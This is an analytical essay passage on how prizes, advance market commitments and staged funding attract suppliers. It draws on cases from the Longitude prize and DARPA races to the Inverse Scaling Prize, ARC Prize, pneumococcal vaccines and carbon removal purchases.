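The organisers received more than 90 tasks over two rounds and gave 11 of them third prizes of $5,000 each. They awarded no first or second prizes, because no task was both convincing and important enough, so they spent $55,000 of the $250,000. In one winning task, models had to finish a famous saying with an unusual word, such as ending "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". Larger models were more likely to write "fonder", because they had learned the saying better. In another, models had to decide whether somebody had been right to take a bet. After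 a few examples in which good bets had paid off and bad ones had not, larger models tended to answer according to the new bet's outcome instead of its odds.

In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) traced the failures to four causes, including models' tendencies to repeat memorised text instead of following instructions and to copy undesirable patterns from the training data. By then, though, larger models had reversed many of the results. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested the 11 tasks on a model with 540 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts in training. As models grew, performance fell and then recovered on six of the tasks, and kept falling on only four. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered every question in the betting task correctly.

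This target also moved, but here the contest still produced something of value. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that trends across smaller models, good or bad, predict the behaviour of larger ones less reliably than researchers had thought. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) borrowed the idea for *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* and found tasks where models did worse when they reasoned for longer. The organisers' decision to withhold the large prizes also looks right in hindsight, since a $100,000 award for a failure that disappeared a few months later would have been poor value.

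### Hidden tests and expert judges

The table compares the most recent contests of each kind that have clear figures. Each average is the money paid divided by the number of entrants or entries.

| Contest | What entrants sent | How organisers scored it | Number | Paid out | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize 2025 | A program | Hidden puzzles | 1,455 teams | About $125,000 | $86 |
| Second mathematics contest | A program | Hidden problems | More than 2,000 teams | About $510,000 | About $250 |
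| Eliciting latent knowledge | A written proposal | Experts looking for counterexamples | 197 proposals | $274,000 | $1,391 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | A set of questions | Results on hidden models, then reviewers | More than 90 tasks | $55,000 | About $600 |

None of these averages would pay for much skilled work, so most entrants must have wanted something besides money, as they did in the car prize that Murray and colleagues studied. A hidden test suits such people because it gives them a score within hours and a public ranking. It also lets the organisers handle thousands of teams at little extra cost. Experts who have to read and attack every proposal cannot handle that many so cheaply, and an entrant who loses may not learn why.

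Judges can recognise a useful idea that would not win a prize based on test scores. The ARC Prize now also uses judges, and it has spent more on papers than on high scores. In 2025 its $50,000 first prize for a paper went to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau for a network with only 7 million parameters. The network did far better on the puzzles than expected for its size but did not win the contest. The top-scoring team received $25,000.

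Experts' judgements are harder to predict. A researcher who thinks judges have only a 50% chance of recognising a successful idea will value their prize half as much as an equal prize decided by a hidden test. This uncertainty matters less for proposals that take a weekend to write, as most entries to the contest on latent knowledge did. For work that takes a year, a sponsor without a reliable test would do better to give a grant, perhaps first for building the test.

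## What attracted suppliers across the cases

The table compares fourteen of the offers.

| Offer | What the funder paid for | How open it was | Who judged | Reward | Who came forward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude, 1714 | A way to find longitude at sea | Anyone | The Commissioners, after a voyage | Up to £20,000 | Harrison, Mayer and over 100 weak proposals | Two working methods; payment dispute until 1773 |
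| Farm machinery shows, 1839–1939 | Better machines | Anyone | The Society's judges and engineers | Medals and small sums | Makers of 15,032 machines | More entrants; uncertain effect on invention |
| Ansari X Prize, 1996 | Two crewed flights to 100 km | Any private team | The organisers | $10 million | 26 teams | Won in 2004 |
| DARPA contests, 2004–2007 | A driverless vehicle that finishes a course | Any team, then selected finalists | DARPA | $1 million to $3.5 million | 89 to 195 applicants | No finishers, then 5, then 6 |
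| Google Moon prize, 2007 | A landing, a 500-metre move and images | Any private team | The organisers | $20 million for first place | Five finalists at the end | Expired in 2018 |
| Pneumococcal AMC, 2009 | Vaccine doses | Any qualifying vaccine; UNICEF divided the orders | An independent committee, WHO and the countries | $1.5 billion in top-ups | GSK, Pfizer, later the Serum Institute | 1.16 billion doses by 2020; little effect on research |
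| Operation Warp Speed, 2020 | Covid-19 vaccines and capacity | Six chosen developers | US drug regulators | Up to $10.8 billion | All six | Four vaccines authorised in the US |
| British antibiotic pilot, 2022 | Access to two drugs | Two existing drugs | NICE | Up to £10 million a year each | Shionogi and Pfizer | Both signed; no evidence of new research |
| Prize for an antibiotic test, 2014 | A fast, cheap test | Anyone | The organisers | £8 million | Sysmex Astrego, the winner | Won in 2024; slow to reach patients |
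| African vaccine accelerator, 2024 | Vaccines made in Africa | Any manufacturer there | WHO and UNICEF tenders | About $1.2 billion | 18 expressions of interest | No payment announced by early December 2026 |
| Frontier, 2022 | Tons of carbon dioxide removed | Chosen from applicants | Frontier, then outside registries | $679 million contracted | Over 500 companies examined | 5% delivered by October 2026 |
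| British AI chips, 2026 | Inference chips | A competition with three winners | The government | £146.8 million | Fractile, OLIX and Lumai won | Chips due to start work in early 2028 |
| ARC Prize, 2025 | A program that solves hidden puzzles | Anyone | A computer | $700,000 for a score of 85% | 1,455 teams | Best score 24% |
| Latent knowledge contest, 2022 | A written proposal | Anyone | Expert readers | $5,000 to $50,000 | 197 proposals | 32 prizes; problem unsolved |

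Most of these offers are well known, and offers that attracted no suppliers are rarely written about. The cases also differ from one another in several ways at once. Comparing them can suggest how important a condition for entry is, but can't prove it.

### Entrants who spent more than they could win

A supplier should enter only if it expects to collect more than it still has to spend. The pneumococcal commitment fits this rule best, because GSK and Pfizer had finished most of their research and each collected more in top-ups than it reported spending on extra capacity.

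The team that won the Ansari prize spent about three times what it won, which counts against the idea that a reward must cover suppliers' costs to attract them. Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School, who studies contests, told Xconomy (2009) that in most contests people "spend way more money than they can make back". He thinks contestants also want status, fun and a chance to learn from their competitors.

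The condition would hold if these other rewards counted as income, but it would then predict little unless the funder could estimate them in advance. The cases do suggest that their value is limited. Enthusiasm was enough to cover a few evenings' work on an AI proposal and about $20 million of the cost of a rocket plane. SpaceIL needed about $80 million beyond the Moon prize and raised most of its money from donors, but arrived a year too late to win. The absolute gap between reward and cost therefore seems to matter more than their ratio. A prize worth a quarter of the cost may be enough for a $10 million project but far too little for a $200 million factory.

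### Tests and promises

DARPA's desert races had the clearest test, which was whether a vehicle finished within ten hours. Nobody finished the first race, but 195 teams applied for the second.

The carbon removal case suggests that suppliers don't need a clear test before they enter. Lithos signed its contract before Frontier had approved a way to measure how much carbon it removed, and Harrison worked for decades towards a test that was just as unclear. A vague test may cause most harm later, when the supplier has spent its money and the funder has to decide whether to pay.

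The evidence is also mixed on whether suppliers need a binding promise. The pneumococcal donors signed a binding pledge, and GSK and Pfizer signed supply contracts nine months later. Antibiotic developers have waited six years for Congress to pass the PASTEUR Act. But Diamandis announced the Ansari prize years before he could pay it, and Allen backed the winning team before the prize was fully funded. The contracts that GSK and Pfizer accepted also guaranteed only a small share of their sales.

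Allen did not depend on the prize, and GSK and Pfizer had customers in richer countries. A firm promise probably matters most to a supplier with no other buyer. Putting the money in a separate account does not fully protect such a supplier, because the account's manager and the donor could later agree to spend it on something else. Kremer and colleagues note that the promise would be firm again if the supplier could sue over such a change.

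### Capital before payment and customers afterwards

The strongest evidence that teams need access to capital comes from the Moon prize, whose organisers blamed its failure on difficulty raising money. But when a contest is cheap to enter, as with solving puzzles, hundreds of teams can compete without an investor.

Funders face a different problem when a supplier already has plenty of capital. Fractile's founder put its November funding round at $720 million, according to EconoTimes' *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million* (2026). A company with that much money can easily take part in an offer like the British chip competition, but it will probably build its product anyway. The offer does most for a supplier that can raise money only with its help. An offtake agreement helps such a supplier more than a prize does, because a lender can rely on the agreement.

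Demand after the funder's money ends clearly mattered at the farm shows, where a medal was valuable because it helped sell machines. Carbon removal companies, however, are building plants with no assured customer after their contracts end. They may be betting that Frontier will renew its offer, as it did in June 2026.

An assured buyer may matter less for getting a product developed than for getting people to use it. Sysmex Astrego developed its urine test without one, but the test has been slow to reach patients.

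### A lump sum or a payment per unit

A lump sum fits a result that needs to happen only once, such as a proof or a published method. It gives the winner no reason to make a second unit. A payment per unit gives the supplier a reason to keep producing, but the supplier then bears the risk that few people will buy. Paying per unit also makes sense only if a widely used product is a valuable one.

*Market Power Screens Willingness-to-Pay* (Weyl and Tirole, 2012) shows how that assumption can fail. In their model, a developer knows how many people would use its product, how much they would pay and what it would cost to create. The funder sees only the price and the number sold. The paper contrasts Netscape Navigator, a web browser that many people used in the 1990s although it was little better than its rivals, with AOL, an online service that had fewer customers but was worth more to each of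 them and charged more.

Suppose two products each cost $15 million to develop and nothing to copy, and demand for each falls in a straight line as its price rises.

| | Popular product | Valuable product |
|---|---|---|
| Users if it is free | 10 million | 2 million |
| Most that anyone would pay | $2 | $40 |
| Total value to users if it is free | $10 million | $40 million |
| Reward at $4 per user, if it is free | $40 million | $8 million |
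| Profit at the price that earns the most | $5 million | $20 million |

Only the valuable product is worth its $15 million cost. A funder that made both products free and paid developers $4 per user would get the popular one instead. If the developers could set their own prices and keep the revenue, only the valuable product would cover its cost. But at its most profitable price of $20, a million people who would have used it for free would not buy it, and would lose $10 million of benefit in total.

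Weyl and Tirole propose a compromise, in which the developer's total reward rises with

*(units sold)^(1 − α) × (price)^α*

If α is 0, only quantity counts. If α is ½, price and quantity count equally, and the developer charges what a monopolist would. Between these values, the developer charges less than a monopolist but still benefits if users will pay a high price. In the example, setting α at 0.4 leads both developers to charge 80% of the monopoly price. The valuable product now scores higher, so the funder can set a reward that covers its cost but not the popular product's. The loss to people who go without falls from $10 million to $6.4 million. With α at 0.25, the popular product would still score higher.

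In this model, full monopoly pricing is never the best policy. Paying for quantity alone is also never best if a fixed payment for any innovation at all would do more harm than good. Price should count for more when similar-looking products differ widely in value and when developers respond strongly to rewards.

Weyl and Tirole think the case for prizes is better for medicines than for software. A clinical trial can measure what a drug does for each patient, so the funder doesn't need a market price to judge its value. Software's value often becomes clear from the market before experts recognize it. By this reasoning, donors can safely pay per dose for a vaccine that has done well in trials. They would be wrong to give much weight to what poor families will pay, because that depends on income as well as on the vaccine's value. A government buying AI chips has better reason to look at what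 other customers pay.

A small charge to the country receiving a vaccine tests only whether the country wants it at all. Kremer and colleagues imagine that genetic engineering wipes out malaria-carrying mosquitoes before a vaccine is ready. Even an excellent vaccine would then be useless, so no country would pay for it and donors would keep their money. But governments can also be slow to adopt anything new, so the researchers suggest charging less for a new vaccine than for an established one, much like offering a free sample.

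Users' choices are a poor guide when users can't observe quality or don't bear the harm. A company that buys carbon removal can't tell from its own experience whether the carbon stayed underground, so somebody else has to measure it. When patients and hospitals use a new antibiotic too freely, much of the harm from resistance falls on others.

### What happens when more people enter

An open offer tends to attract more entrants, which leaves each with a smaller chance of winning. In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) measured how this affects the work, using records from 2001 to 2007 from TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. At each event, programmers had 75 minutes to solve three problems. A computer tested their answers and gave more points for faster ones. TopCoder divided the entrants, often several hundred,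 into groups of up to 20 that competed for rank and any prize money.

Group sizes varied partly because some people signed up and then didn't appear. These people hadn't seen the problems and didn't know their rivals, so group size was close to random. Boudreau and colleagues compared groups working on the same problem and adjusted for the members' past ratings. Their data covered 645 problems and had 9,661 observations, each for one group and one problem.

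About half the problems belonged to a single field, such as geometry or sorting, and had fairly standard solutions. The others combined several fields, which made it harder to know which approach would work. The table gives the change in points for each additional competitor.

| Type of problem | Average score | Best score in the group |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | −4.6 | −0.9 (no clear effect) |
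| Single field | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Several fields | −2.3 | +2.2 |

The average score was about 283, so adding five people to a group of 15 would lower it by about 8%. The best score held up much better, because each additional person added a chance of an unusually good answer. On problems that combined several fields, that added chance seems to have more than made up for the lost effort. Boudreau and colleagues recommend open entry only for highly uncertain problems.

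The two kinds of problem clearly differ, but the gain of 2.2 points is less certain. The published standard errors imply a margin of roughly four points either way. The researchers also infer effort from scores instead of observing it. Scores fell by almost the same amount in larger groups before the stage where members could win points by finding faults in one another's code, so that stage probably explains little of the drop. The effect also appeared in contests with no cash prize.

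The TopCoder programmers had already entered the contest, and they were risking little more than 75 minutes. A company considering a vaccine plant can stay out, so additional rivals could do a funder much more harm than they did TopCoder. Nearly all the groups also had 15 to 20 members, so we can learn little from them about the effect of adding a second or third supplier.

*Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* corrects an earlier model in which everyone makes less effort as the field grows. In the corrected model, the most expert contestants may work harder, because a larger field raises the standard they have to beat. TopCoder's results suggest otherwise. Each additional competitor lowered the score at the 90th percentile by 9.4 points and the median by only 1.7, but scores could not fall below zero, which may exaggerate the difference.

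A funder can roughly calculate whether attracting more teams would help its own offer. If five teams each have an independent 20% chance of success, doubling the field to ten raises the chance that at least one succeeds only if each team's chance stays above about 10.6%.

### One winner, several winners or the best entry

According to earlier theory summarised by Boudreau and colleagues, a single prize works well when contestants have similar ability and don't mind risk, while several prizes are better when ability varies and contestants dislike risk. Suppose a favourite has a 60% chance of coming first and a 20% chance of coming second, while an outsider's chances are 10% and 30%. A single $10 million prize is worth, on average, $6 million to the favourite and $1 million to the outsider. If it is split into prizes of $7 million and $3 million, the favourite can expect $4.8 million and the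 outsider $1.6 million. The split is useful if the outsider would otherwise stay away, but not if the favourite needs to expect $5 million to enter.

When the wanted result is a product, some of the benefit of another supplier may go to people the funder wasn't trying to help. Kremer and colleagues expected most of the gain from the Serum Institute's entry to come from more competition outside the Gavi countries, and inside them after the AMC ended. Reserving money for a late entrant is easier to justify if the funder also cares about those buyers.

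A funder also has to decide whether to reward a fixed goal or the best entry. With a fixed goal, it can keep its money if nothing is good enough, but it has to guess how hard the task is. The ARC Prize's target was too hard for its entrants in 2024, yet a commercial model passed it within weeks. Paying for the best entry avoids that guess, and entrants know somebody will win. But the funder may pay for something mediocre, and an entrant can't judge its chances without knowing how good its rivals are.

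In 2005, DARPA combined a minimum standard with a competition by paying the team whose vehicle finished fastest, provided it finished within ten hours. The farm judges did something similar when they withheld medals from poor machines. This is usually the best arrangement if the funder can set a minimum standard but doesn't know how far anyone can exceed it.

### Who may enter and who owns the result

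The main argument for an open offer is that the funder may not know who has the answer. Boudreau and colleagues cite a study of InnoCentive, a company that posts research problems online. It found that solvers were more likely to succeed when a problem was further from their own field. This is encouraging for open offers, though the outsiders who enter may be the few who already have a good idea.

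Choosing suppliers is safer late in development, when published trials show a funder how well a product works. But a funder that chooses may take years to try an unfamiliar method. Gulam (2026), in *Oman’s 44.01 secures $11.7mn carbon-removal offtake deals*, describes 44.01's October contract as Frontier's first purchase of removal by turning carbon dioxide into solid minerals underground. Frontier had already been buying carbon removal for more than four years. The delay may have been sensible, but under an open offer 44.01 would not have needed Frontier to choose it.

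Ownership of the result affects who enters as well as who benefits. *Rewards versus Intellectual Property Rights*, by Shavell and van Ypersele, analyses a system in which the government pays the inventor and anyone may then use the invention. The ARC Prize has a similar rule, and it lost its top-scoring team in 2024. An inventor who can choose between a patent worth $25 million and a prize of $10 million will keep the patent. An optional prize therefore tends to attract inventions with small private markets. That suits a funder that wants to supply what the market won't, but not one that wants the best method made public.

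Spulber (2014) argues in *Prices versus Prizes* against replacing market prices for inventions with government prizes, because market prices help guide invention and its commercial use. His argument is strongest for products like chips, whose buyers can pay, and weakest for a vaccine whose users cannot. The pneumococcal commitment did not require a choice between market prices and prizes. Companies kept their patents and accepted a price cap in poor countries, which cost them little because they could still charge more elsewhere.

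### Stages and deadlines

Paying in stages helps suppliers that lack capital, and it can give them more for the same public money. If a government borrows at 4% and a company's investors want a 10% return, a milestone payment due in two years is worth 89 cents to the company for every dollar it costs the government today, against 64 cents for a payment due in eight years. But the government has to decide what counts as progress, and it may pay for several early stages without getting a finished product, as happened with the Moon prize.

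Staged payments work best when an early step is useful evidence of later success. DARPA's short test drives were a good guide to which vehicles would do well in the desert, but an early drawing of a Moon lander is much weaker evidence of whether it will land.

A deadline limits how long the funder must hold the money, and it made it possible to insure the Ansari prize. A deadline can also encourage suppliers to build larger plants so that they collect the money sooner.

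A single deadline can exclude a team that is only slightly late. A funder could announce at the outset that the reward will shrink by, say, a tenth for every year after the target date, rather than extending the deadline or starting a new contest. Late teams would then still have a reason to finish, and early teams would keep an advantage.

### When to pay for the work itself

Most offers that led to a working result included some push funding. The Commissioners gave Harrison grants, DARPA paid its best teams in advance in 2007, and governments helped to pay for Covid-19 vaccine trials. Pure pull funding worked when somebody other than the funder was willing to pay first, as with the farm shows, the Ansari prize and DARPA's 2005 race. Farm machinery makers had paying customers, and Allen financed a rocket plane. Many of the 2005 teams had donated equipment, and the leading ones came from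 universities.

Push funding is the better choice when nobody can yet define success, or when waiting for proof would do too much harm, as with vaccine factories in 2020. Funders can also require grant recipients to publish their failures, while the losers of a contest usually have little reason to write theirs up.

Suppliers tend to need push funding most when the funder is least able to choose among them. A small team with an early idea has trouble raising money, but it knows much more than the funder about whether the idea will work. Once trial results let the funder judge the idea, investors can judge it too. A reasonable response is to give small sums to many teams and make large payments only for delivery, as Frontier does with its prepurchases and offtakes.

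### Why politicians choose products that are nearly finished

Politicians have little incentive to commit to paying for a product that is years away, even though the commitment costs the government little unless somebody develops the product. As Kremer and colleagues argued about vaccines, such a product has few lobbyists and brings politicians little credit while they are in office.

Several of the cases fit this account. Donors adopted the pneumococcal commitment but not the malaria one that the same expert committee had recommended. The British antibiotic scheme accepts only drugs on the market or close to it. When the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade announced its chip contracts, it began with the 450 jobs it expected them to create, a benefit ministers can cite long before anyone has tested a chip.

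Parliament was an exception in 1714, choosing a distant target when the existing methods worked only in theory. Frontier also buys from companies with years of development ahead of them, but its members are businesses, which don't have to win elections.

Lobbying can continue after a government has chosen its target. Companies will press for a specification that their own product meets and a rival's doesn't. Kremer and colleagues also warn that once donors have picked a disease and set money aside, the people who design the contract will care more about getting a product to market than about saving money. MSF's complaint about the pneumococcal price is consistent with this, although a generous price may still have been right.

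One suggested remedy is to have several groups design commitments for different products and compete for the money. Each group would then have a reason to keep its price down and point out waste in the other proposals. But judges who want quick results will still choose whatever is closest to completion. To get a commitment for a product that is far from completion, donors would probably have to reserve part of the money for one before the competition began.
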